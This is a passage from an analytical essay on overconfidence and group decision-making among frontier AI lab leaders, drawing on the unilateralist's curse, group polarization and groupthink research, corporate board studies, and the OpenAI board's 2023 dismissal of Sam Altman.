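*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the result depends on companies acting on their first impression. A careful company would reason that its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others probably saw a problem it missed, so it should hold back more often. Suppose there are 15 such companies, each with an impression that is right 75% of the time and each willing to act when the odds are better than even. A company with a favorable impression should then go ahead only about 15% of the time. Some businesses seem to reason this way when bidding in auctions, but it isn't clear that AI companies do. A rival's decision to go ahead seems to make them hurry, and they have little reason to read a rival's hesitation as a warning.

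Another objection is that acting without permission has often been good for the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that following their own advice throughout history would have helped. They gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most people with access to them. But they added that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

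In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argued that laws, markets and negotiations usually keep the unilateralist's curse under control. For example, a drug researcher can pass along a promising molecule that might have side effects, because many later tests will look for them. He expected the curse to matter most where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he thought future AI would meet all three conditions. That seems right when a developer decides alone whether to train a model, but less so when a government or another company can still prevent the harm.

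The hardest question is whether it matters who builds the system. Bostrom and colleagues assumed it doesn't, but Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be among the leaders. If so, a system that would be harmful if a reckless company built it might be beneficial if a careful one did.

Any AI company can believe it is the most careful. If five companies believe this, at least four are wrong. One may be right, so the belief alone doesn't prove overplacement in any particular company. Proving that would require comparing what the companies do.

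Competition can also lead a well-calibrated company to take a terrible risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally, whoever caused it. Suppose a company expects a rival to build the system if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. The company does better by going first whether it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, because it faces the same chance either way. Its decision would be the same if its leaders forecast catastrophe more accurately.

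That conclusion doesn't follow if waiting would reduce the danger, for example because the rival would wait too or researchers would have time to fix a problem. The claim that "someone else will build it anyway" is therefore also a forecast, and a convenient one for a company that wants to go ahead, so leaders can be overconfident about it too.

### Open warnings

The leaders of AI companies have publicly acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Almost a year later, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of how capable AI was becoming.

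In September 2026, Amodei also argued that companies should slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up, and Altman took a similar position, Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Umoh pointed out that Amodei's limits depended on the whole industry agreeing to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training on their own, which is better evidence that they take the danger seriously, because delaying training sets a company back more than publishing an essay does.

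These warnings suggest that the leaders are aware of the risk, but they don't show that the leaders are well calibrated, since 25% might be far too low or far too high. A leader can also be realistic about AI in general and overconfident about his own company, just as a driver can know the accident statistics and still text at the wheel.

### The critics' case

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that would benefit it.

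The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Some run their own AI companies and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers, but most of the prominent ones are academics with no obvious commercial interest.

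The strongest part of the case against Anthropic is the comparison between the company's warnings and its behavior. If its leaders believe that self-improving AI could be catastrophic, they need a very good reason to try to build it before anyone else. They usually say that they would handle it more safely than their rivals, which is harder to believe if they have weakened their safety commitments. The statement also describes Anthropic as trying "to amass power in the name of the greater good," which resembles one of Owen and Davidson's signs of hubris, a moral vision that replaces concern for practicality or cost.

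But most of these are charges of recklessness and hypocrisy, and a company could be guilty of both and still estimate the danger correctly. The statement contains no forecasts, and its signatories don't agree on how dangerous AI is. One of them, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would very likely kill everyone. Another, Guillaume Verdon, helped found a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. If Anthropic's leaders are overconfident, Soares would probably say they are too sure of their safeguards, and Verdon that they are too sure of the danger.

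## How group discussion changes judgment and confidence

The leaders of a frontier AI lab usually discuss a big decision before they make it. Discussion can correct one person's overconfidence, but it can also make the group overconfident. Groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned when they talk, and discussion raises members' confidence more reliably than their accuracy.

Discussion can still be useful. What people tell each other sometimes justifies an extreme conclusion, and in some experiments groups did much better after talking. Most of this evidence comes from short experiments with students or members of the public.

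### From the "risky shift" to group polarization

Group polarization occurs when members' average view is more extreme after a discussion than before it, and on the same side of neutral. Cass Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) describes it as a regular result of deliberation and applies it to both groups and their individual members.

Suppose five people rate a plan from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent), with 5 as neutral. Before talking they give it 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, for an average of 6.6. Afterward they give it 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, for an average of 7.6. The group has polarized because its average has moved further from neutral, even though the highest rating fell from 9 to 8. The five people also agree more than they did before, whereas in politics "polarization" usually means that two camps move apart.

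Research on the subject began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT. His participants answered a questionnaire about imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer has a secure job with a modest salary and could leave it for a new company that might fail. Participants chose the lowest chance of the company's success at which he should take the new job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, or never. They answered alone first, then agreed on an answer as a group. On average, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone. In later studies, the members' private answers shifted too, and the shift lasted at least two to six weeks.

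This "risky shift" surprised psychologists, who had expected groups to be moderate, and more than 300 studies followed. But groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, such as whether a father of two should sell his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. In general, groups took more risk when their members already leaned toward risk, and less when they leaned toward caution.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same effect in attitudes unrelated to risk. They asked French secondary-school students about President Charles de Gaulle, whom the students rather liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. Discussion strengthened both attitudes. Moscovici and Zavalloni called the general effect group polarization.

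The shifts are usually modest, typically less than one point on a ten-point scale in the dilemma studies. Polarization can also make groups more cautious as well as more reckless. If a lab's leaders start out worried about a model, talking to each other should make them more worried.

### Why groups polarize

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. According to persuasive arguments theory, people change their minds because they hear new arguments. Members of a group that leans toward a plan know more arguments for it than against it, so most of the new arguments they hear from each other support it. According to social comparison theory, people change because they want the others to think well of them. Someone who thought she was bold may discover that everyone else is just as bold, and so take a bolder position.

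In a 1975 experiment, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to separate the effect of knowing others' choices from the effect of hearing their reasons by telling people only what others had chosen. People changed their own choices if they then had time to think of arguments about the same dilemma, but not if they had to write about a different one. This suggests that knowing what others think matters mainly because it makes people think of reasons.

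Vinokur and Burnstein ran a stronger test in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. In most groups, the majority leans one way and both theories predict the same shift, so they formed groups with two camps of similar size. The camps should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with those on their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears arguments it hadn't considered. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together. They converged least on popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments. The groups' averages still became somewhat more extreme, but this shift was small by comparison.

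In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argued that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. Other psychologists disagreed, and some experiments found small shifts when people learned only each other's positions. Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles in 1986 and concluded that both explanations were right. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and 0.44 in tests of social comparison. These figures show how strongly the shifts depended on each factor, not how far the groups moved. Arguments seem to matter more when a question has a correct answer and the group wants to find it, and comparison for questions of value and in groups that want harmony.

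People's views can also become more extreme when they repeat them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and heard the others speak about it. People who expressed their views more often became more extreme, and the effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments.

### Like-minded citizens in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) tested polarization outside the laboratory with 63 citizens from two Colorado cities. People from liberal Boulder and people from conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The members of each group also agreed with each other more afterward, even in their anonymous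 answers, so they weren't just being polite.

This experiment was small, and its 63 participants provide much less evidence than 63 independent cases would, because people who discuss an issue together influence each other. But the result fits the laboratory findings. *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on Chinese corporate boards.

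The political scientist James Fishkin organizes discussions among people with opposing views, who receive briefing materials with arguments from each side. Sunstein (2000) noted that these groups do not systematically polarize, which he attributed to the unusual setting. In one case, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Political discussion therefore doesn't have to make people more extreme, though it probably will if they talk only to people who already agree with them.

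The leaders of a frontier lab disagree about many things, but nearly all of them chose to work at a company that builds the most capable AI it can. They may all agree that such AI should be built, and in this respect they are more like the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups.

### When an extreme conclusion is rational

A group can be right to end up more extreme than any of its members. Suppose three directors start with no idea whether a new model has some dangerous ability, so each puts the chance at 50%. Each then studies a different test, and each concludes that the chance is 70%. If the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one tells us nothing about errors in the others, each director's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. By Bayes' rule, the joint odds are

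(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

which is a probability of about 93%. None of the directors believed this before the meeting, but it is what all their evidence supports.

Now suppose all three directors reached 70% by reading the same report. They have only one piece of evidence, so they should stay at 70%. If they treat their agreement as three separate confirmations, they count the report three times and reach 93%. Seven directors who made this mistake would reach 99.7%.

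Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If *n* people start from even odds and share some evidence, the correct joint odds are

(each member's odds multiplied together) / (odds from the shared evidence alone)^(*n* − 1).

Suppose three directors have all read a report that would justify 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5, and each has separate evidence that raises her confidence to 70%, or odds of about 2.33. Multiplying the three directors' odds gives about 12.7, but this counts the shared report three times. Dividing by 1.5² removes the two extra copies and gives joint odds of about 5.6, or about 85%.

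| What the three directors' 70% rests on | Correct joint probability |
|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 93% |
| One shared report, plus a separate piece of evidence each | 85% |
| One shared report | 70% |

Double counting makes forecasts less accurate. If directors say 93% for claims that come true 70% of the time, their expected Brier score is about 0.26, compared with 0.21 for saying 70% (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly better than saying 93%.

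The economist Joel Sobel concluded from a mathematical model that any combination of members' initial recommendations and final group decision could be rational, depending on how information was distributed among the members. An extreme decision therefore doesn't prove that the group made a mistake. Judging whether it did requires knowing what information each member had and how much of it overlapped.

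Sobel also distinguished pooling information from pooling preferences. If everyone in a group prefers one restaurant to another, the group has little reason to pick the second. But if everyone thinks a bridge is safe and each person has noticed a different small crack, the group may rightly conclude that it is unsafe. Stoner's dilemmas asked what odds people would accept, which is at least partly a matter of preference, so this defense fits the original risky shift less well.

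It also fits the Colorado groups poorly. Their members probably heard some new arguments, but a group of liberals will mostly produce liberal ones, and a careful listener would allow for that bias. The same problem arises at a lab if people with worrying evidence have left or aren't at the meeting.

### Talking raises confidence more than accuracy

In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) asked people to predict sports results, talk to others, and then make a final prediction alone. Talking made them more confident but did not make them more accurate, better calibrated, or better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones.

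In experiments with dilemmas like Stoner's, Heath and Gonzalez found little sign that people became less confident when they heard that others disagreed, which they should have if they were talking to gather information. Even when everyone else disagreed, people often kept both their choice and their confidence in it. In another experiment, people became more confident after building a case for their position without talking to anyone. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that discussion raises confidence largely because it makes people explain themselves. If so, a founder might leave a meeting more confident in a decision mainly because he spent an hour defending it.

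Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 discussions among 211 teams. People first answered questions alone, such as what Neptune's diameter is or when the printing press was invented. They then talked for a few minutes and answered again, without having to match anyone else's answer. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Ike Silver said that groups became more confident about 90% of the time, but their average answers improved only about 55% or 60% of the time.

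Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 130 and 160. The average of their guesses is 110, but their average error is 35. If they talk and all settle on 110, the group's average hasn't improved, yet each person is now off by only 10. Discussion can therefore make individuals much more accurate without improving on a simple average of their original guesses. The sports predictions in Heath and Gonzalez's study are better evidence that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

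### Pairs and outside advice

Confidence gained from discussion can make people less willing to listen to those outside it. *The Cost of Collaboration* (Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, 2012) compared how individuals and pairs used advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities, including some about American geography and commerce, either alone or with a partner. They then saw estimates from another person or pair and could revise their own. Each round paid a bonus of $30, minus $1 for every percentage point of error.

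Pairs gave the advice a weight of about 0.20, compared with about 0.32 for individuals. As in the experiments on power, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The pairs were also more confident. Their first estimates were slightly more accurate than the individuals', but this advantage disappeared once everyone had seen the advice. If the pairs had given the advice as much weight as the individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly better.

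Critics replied that pairs should give outside advice less weight than individuals do. An individual who receives one other person's estimate has two opinions to combine, so she should give the advice a weight of 1/2. A pair has three, so it should give the advice a weight of 1/3. Pairs should therefore give advice two-thirds of the weight that individuals do, which is close to what they did, so on this reading they were about as stubborn as individuals.

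Minson and Mueller (2013) answered that a pair's joint estimate doesn't contain two independent opinions, because the partners had started talking before either of them settled on a number. The joint estimates were off by 40.4 points on average, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately would have given an error of 34.4. As with the shared-evidence problem, agreement between two people who have influenced each other is weaker evidence than it seems.

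Researchers in Germany later repeated the experiment three times with university students. Pairs again gave advice less weight than individuals did (0.18 to 0.23, compared with 0.29 to 0.36). In the first of these experiments, pairs did this even on questions where their first estimates were no better than individuals', as well as on questions where they were much better. Pairs seem to rely on a general belief that two people judge better than one, without checking whether it is true of the particular question.

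Nobody knows whether this applies equally to larger groups that have worked together for years. If it does, a leadership team that has reached agreement will not listen well to an outside evaluator, even one with new evidence.

### Information that everyone already has

A group should gain most from discussion when its members know different things, but groups spend much of their time on what everyone already knows. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to release a model. All three know the same four reasons to release it, and each also knows two reasons to wait that the others don't. Each director therefore favors release, but together they know six reasons to wait, so if all the reasons are equally strong, the group should wait. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

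An honest discussion may not fix this problem. Suppose each director independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any reason she knows. A reason that all three know then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of being mentioned, while a reason that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the directors will hear 2.6 of the four shared reasons to release the model but only 1.8 of the six unshared reasons to wait, which makes the wrong decision look better.

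In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When they divided the information so that no member could see all of the best candidate's advantages, only 18% did.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also did better when they brought up more of the information that only one member had.

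In these experiments, researchers deliberately arrange the information so that everyone starts out wrong. In ordinary decisions, what everybody knows probably favors the right choice more often than not. But labs divide their work among specialists, and only the person who ran a particular test might know some of the reasons not to release a model. Executives who have all read the same summary could easily miss those reasons.

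### Groupthink

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed the best-known explanation for bad group decisions, which he called groupthink. He thought that cohesive groups put agreement ahead of examining alternatives, especially if they are isolated from outsiders, under stress, and led by someone who makes his preference clear. The symptoms include a feeling of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters, and members who keep their doubts to themselves. Unlike polarization, groupthink doesn't require anyone's views to become more extreme.

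Janis based the idea of groupthink on case studies of American foreign policy, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger had serious doubts about the plan but said little in the key meetings. Janis also blamed groupthink for the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and for the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. For comparison, he described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy consulted many of the same advisers but had them argue over several options, sometimes without him in the room.

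Janis's case studies have the same weakness as the famous examples of hubris, because he knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for the symptoms.

Laboratory tests have supported only part of Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers had teams discuss a crisis in a school district. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders announced their own preference first. How well the members knew each other made no clear difference, although cohesion was central to Janis's theory. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the experiments on cohesion and found that groups whose cohesion came from members liking each other tended to make worse decisions, while groups united by commitment to the task tended to make better ones.

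Historical evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people use a standard set of descriptions to rate how groups had worked, in Janis's cases and others. The symptoms of groupthink were associated with faults in how a group was organized and led, but not with cohesion or stress.

Janis described groupthink as a single syndrome that begins with cohesion, and the evidence for that is weak. Some parts of his account have much better support. Leaders who announce their preference early seem to narrow the discussion, and people sometimes keep doubts to themselves. Outsiders therefore can't tell much about how well a lab's founders decide from knowing that they are old friends. It would be more useful to know whether the chief executive speaks first, and when somebody last talked him out of something.

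### When discussion improves judgment

Discussion works best on problems whose answer people can recognize once someone explains it, because a single member with the right argument can convince everyone else. In one logic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups.

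Groups can also do well on questions of fact. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment with a large live audience. People answered alone and then discussed some of the questions for a minute each in groups of five. The analysis covered 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual answers. The groups didn't talk to each other, so one group's error could still cancel out another's, an advantage that a company with a single leadership team doesn't have.

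Mellers (2014) reported that teamwork also improved both the calibration of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. These volunteers had months to share information and wanted to score well on accuracy, so they had better reasons to listen to each other than strangers in a three-minute experiment did.

Silver and colleagues found that discussion was more likely to make a group's average answer more accurate when the members with better answers had also reported more confidence beforehand. The improvement depended on members' confidence relative to each other, not on the group's overall confidence.

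Silver and colleagues' explanation is that groups listen to their most confident members. In the earlier example, the true value is 100 and the four guesses average 110. Suppose everyone moves halfway toward the most confident member's guess. If she guessed 90, the new average is 100, which is correct. If she guessed 160, the new average is 135, and the error has grown from 10 to 35.

Koriat (2015) found that discussion can also amplify a common error. He gave pairs some questions that most people get right and others that most people get wrong. Discussion improved their answers to the first kind but worsened their answers to the second, because people who make a common mistake are often confident about it. Discussion had a larger effect than choosing the more confident partner's answer, perhaps because the partners also gave each other reasons.

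In four experiments on pairs, Minson (2011) found that partners gave each other's estimates too little weight, especially when those estimates were far from their own. Reaching a joint estimate still made them more accurate, and discussion helped more than just trading numbers. They also improved more when they asked for their partner's reasons than when they explained their own. But long-term dance partners who estimated the scores of their own performances gained nothing from working together, because both were too optimistic in the same way.

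The dancers may be the closest comparison to a lab's founders, because both groups judge work they have done together and want it to be good. Founders also have no track record of predicting catastrophes, so when they judge that risk, they may end up trusting whoever sounds most confident.

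## Polarization and overconfidence on corporate boards

Boards meet in private, so researchers usually infer what happened in a meeting from the directors' past experience and the board's decision. Such studies suggest that boards polarize, and that boards whose directors have recently made acquisitions go on to make worse ones. But other explanations fit much of the same data.

There is also evidence that companies' results vary more under powerful chief executives and less under larger boards, which matters when the worst results can't be reversed. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best-known board decision at a frontier lab. It may show a small group's overconfidence, or a board that was right about its chief executive but too weak to make the dismissal last.

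### Takeover premiums

*Group polarization on corporate boards* (Zhu, 2013) tested whether boards polarize when they decide how far above the market price to bid for another company. Nobody had recorded what the directors thought before each meeting, so Zhu estimated their views from their experience. Many directors sit on several boards, and one who has seen companies pay 50% above the market price will presumably find that more normal than one who has seen 20%.

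The test compares the premium a board pays with the average premium its directors have seen before:

premium paid = neutral premium + slope × (directors' past average − neutral premium)

If the slope is 1, the board pays the average premium its directors have seen before. If the slope is below 1, the board moves toward the neutral premium, and if it is above 1, the board polarizes by moving further from it. For example, if the neutral premium is 35% and the slope is 1.2, directors who have seen an average premium of 45% will pay 47%, and directors who have seen an average of 25% will pay 23%.

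Zhu found strong support for polarization in both directions. His dissertation, also called *Group Polarization on Corporate Boards*, used records of decisions that Fortune 500 directors had experienced at American public companies from 1991 to 2006. It found polarization in decisions about executive pay and diversification as well as acquisition premiums. Zhu developed the argument about pay in *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation*, which focuses on outside directors, who don't work for the company.

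Polarization was weaker when the directors in the minority had more experience with the type of decision, or more power, than those in the majority. It was stronger when directors started further apart and when the board had more influence over management. How similar the minority's past decisions were, compared with the majority's, made no significant difference.

Boards whose members were demographically similar polarized less, a result that runs against the usual advice to appoint a more varied board. Perhaps directors listen more carefully to a dissenter who resembles them.

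### Chinese companies in bad years

Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to 2,537 Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2018. They looked only at years when a company's return on assets was below a weighted average of its own past returns, because a board then has a reason to consider changing course. They measured change by how much a company shifted its advertising, research, plant, overheads, inventories and debt, compared with others in its industry. They used the average amount of change that directors had seen in bad years over the previous four years as a proxy for the directors' starting views.

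The slope was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.40), so if directors had seen 1 point more change than the neutral level, their company tended to change by 1.27 points more. The statistical model left 87% of the variation between companies unexplained, so polarization explains at most a modest part of why some change more than others.

Boards with more women polarized less. In the model, the effect disappeared once women held about 22% of the seats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that female directors encourage fuller debate, so minority opinions get more consideration.

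Results on powerful boards differ between China and the United States. In China, boards that were more powerful than their chief executives polarized less, perhaps because dissenting directors had less to fear. In the United States, boards with more influence polarized more, perhaps because they could act on a view that discussion had already made too extreme. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that wants less polarization would give its board more power under the first and less under the second. The Chinese findings also may not apply elsewhere, since Zhang and colleagues think a cultural preference for harmony may have strengthened the effect.

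### Can a slope above 1 arise without discussion?

Random error in measuring directors' views would normally lower the slope, so such error is unlikely to explain a slope above 1. But lasting differences between companies could raise the slope above 1 even if the directors never spoke to each other.

Suppose a company always changes 1 point more than average. Its directors got 80% of their experience on its own board and 20% on boards of average companies, so the change they have seen is 0.8 points above average. If the company carries on as before, it will again change 1 point more than average, which is 1.25 times its directors' average deviation and would look like polarization.

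Zhang and colleagues included each company's own past decisions in the directors' average, which could explain part of their result. Their adjustments for industry, company size and other differences should have removed some of this problem, and random variation from year to year counteracts it. It is hard to say how much remains.

The seller and any rival bidders influence the takeover premium, so it isn't purely the board's choice. A company planning an expensive takeover might also recruit directors who have approved expensive ones before.

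A better test would compare directors' private views before a meeting with the board's decision. Zhang and colleagues recommend questionnaires for this and acknowledge that boardroom discussion remained a "black box" in their own study. Until someone collects such data, the laboratory experiments are better evidence that discussion causes polarization, and the board studies suggest that something similar may happen when experienced people make decisions about real money.

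### Boards that have recently made acquisitions

A board can also be overconfident because its individual members already were. In *Board Overconfidence in Mergers & Acquisitions*, Kind and Twardawski (2016) argued that directors who complete an acquisition credit their own skill, since winning a bidding contest feels like success whether or not the purchase turns out well. They counted directors as overconfident if they had taken part in at least one completed acquisition in the previous three years, as a director, chief executive or finance chief of any company. On average, 53% of a board's directors met this criterion.

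Researchers examined 468 acquisitions of public companies by American buyers between 2009 and 2013. When fewer than half the directors counted as overconfident, the buyer's stock beat the market by 1.93% over the five days around the announcement. When a majority did, it lagged the market by 0.30%. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of overconfident directors, roughly one more person, was associated with a return about 0.3 points lower and a premium about 2 points higher. The link with returns remained when they accounted for the chief executive's own recent acquisitions.

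One of their examples is Hewlett-Packard, where in 2010 an interim chief executive who had never made an acquisition in that role replaced Mark Hurd, who had made several. Two months later, the company still won a bidding contest for the data-storage firm 3PAR, and Hewlett-Packard's value fell by 4.3%. In the 180 days before the announcement, the interim chief executive had sold 10,050 of her shares, while nine directors had bought a total of 41,448. The directors' purchases fit the idea that the board wanted the deal more than she did.

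Directors on boards that counted as more overconfident bought more of their own company's stock before acquisitions, but the correlation was weak (0.11). The measure of overconfidence may mostly identify companies that make frequent acquisitions, because every director who was on the board when the company made an acquisition last year counts as overconfident this year. Later acquisitions could be worse simply because the company bought the best targets first.

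The results also depend on the three-year window. They were similar with a two-year window, but smaller and no longer statistically significant with a four-year window. Kind and Twardawski had fewer acquisitions in the four-year test, and they suggest that a longer window starts to pick up useful experience. If so, the same past acquisition could count as a source of overconfidence or of skill depending on its date. Twardawski and Kind again reported strong support for their predictions in the published version, *Board overconfidence in mergers and acquisitions* (2023).

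Other measures are even less direct. Brahma, Boateng and Ahmad (2023), in *Board overconfidence and M&A performance*, studied 754 British deals and used the share of men on the board as one sign of overconfidence, reasoning that men are more overconfident investors on average. Deals made by boards with a higher share of men performed worse, but the share of men could affect acquisitions in other ways. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treated the share of women as a sign of how open a board's discussions are. None of these researchers compared directors' forecasts with actual outcomes.

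### Directors who have served together for years

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Board Groupthink*, looked for groupthink at about 1,500 large, medium-sized and small American companies from 1996 to 2010. They assumed that directors who spend years together become cohesive and stop questioning each other. Their main measures were:

- the average time that each pair of directors had served together, which was 5.7 years
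- the average time that directors had been on the board, which was 9.3 years
- the share of directors who had served at least nine years, which was 39%

They combined these into a single score and compared it with Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. On average, the score was not significantly related to company value.

The relationship was more negative in fast-changing industries, those with rapid growth, heavy research spending, many mergers or quickly shifting competition. The researchers estimated that long shared service was associated with lower company value at about a quarter of the companies, those in the fastest-changing industries. The pattern was concentrated among companies with small boards and companies whose directors had few connections to other boards.

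This description seems to fit a frontier lab, which has a small board in a fast-changing industry. But Coles and colleagues measured familiarity, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that familiarity alone causes groupthink. Shared service may help some companies, because directors who know each other can coordinate more easily. Later research using the overlap measure found that more overlap was associated with higher value at complex companies and lower value at fast-changing ones. The researchers also acknowledged that they couldn't rule out some other cause.

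Counting shared board service would miss much of what matters at a lab. The Amodei siblings worked together at OpenAI, but the count would start only when both had joined Anthropic's board.

### Why powerful leaders and small boards may be risky

Most of these studies test whether a board makes worse decisions on average. But a company's best and worst results can become more extreme while its average stays the same, and two well-known studies examined this.

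In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira argued that a chief executive's good and bad judgments both have larger effects when nobody else can moderate them. Their measures of a chief executive's power included being a founder, being the only executive on the board, and also chairing it. They found that American companies with more powerful chief executives had more variable stock returns.

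Shijun Cheng found in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (2008) that companies with larger boards had less variable stock returns and profits. They also made fewer acquisitions. Cheng argued that a larger board has to make more compromises before it can agree, so its decisions are less extreme.

This is compatible with the research on polarization. Averaging several people's judgments cancels some of their individual errors, and discussion may then push the average further from neutral. The table gives the standard deviation of a board's judgment if one director's is 1. The last column uses the Chinese slope of 1.27 as an illustration.

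| Directors | Independent judgments | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.5, then polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Seven directors whose mistakes are independent are much steadier than one person, even if discussion polarizes them somewhat. Almost all of this advantage disappears if the directors tend to make the same mistakes and then polarize.

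Shareholders can spread their risk over many companies, but diversification doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that affects everyone. Suppose the results of a decision follow a normal distribution, and anything more than three standard deviations below the average is an irreversible disaster. The chance of disaster is about 0.13%. If the standard deviation rises by a quarter while the average and the disaster threshold stay the same, the chance is about 0.82%, or six times as high. Over ten such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 1.3% to 7.9%.

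This calculation is only an analogy for AI companies, since the studies measured financial results, not harm to outsiders. The studies also don't prove that power or board size is the cause. Young, risky companies are more likely to have a founder in charge and a small board, and adjusting for size and age may not remove all such differences. A steadier board isn't always safer, either, because a lab heading for disaster needs directors who can agree on drastic action.

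### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." By late on November 21, they had agreed to take him back.

Four of the board's six directors made the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The other three didn't work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held the remaining seats. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the board hadn't replaced them.

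Much of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of repeatedly lying and setting executives against each other. He testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

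The outside directors also had evidence of their own. In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The strength of this case depends partly on how much the directors' evidence overlapped, because four people persuaded by the same memo have only one piece of evidence. Toner's account suggests they had evidence beyond the memo, but nobody has published what each director believed before reading it.

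Toner said the directors told almost nobody about their decision in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, learned of it the night before. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard only minutes before the public did. Altman had no chance to answer the accusations.

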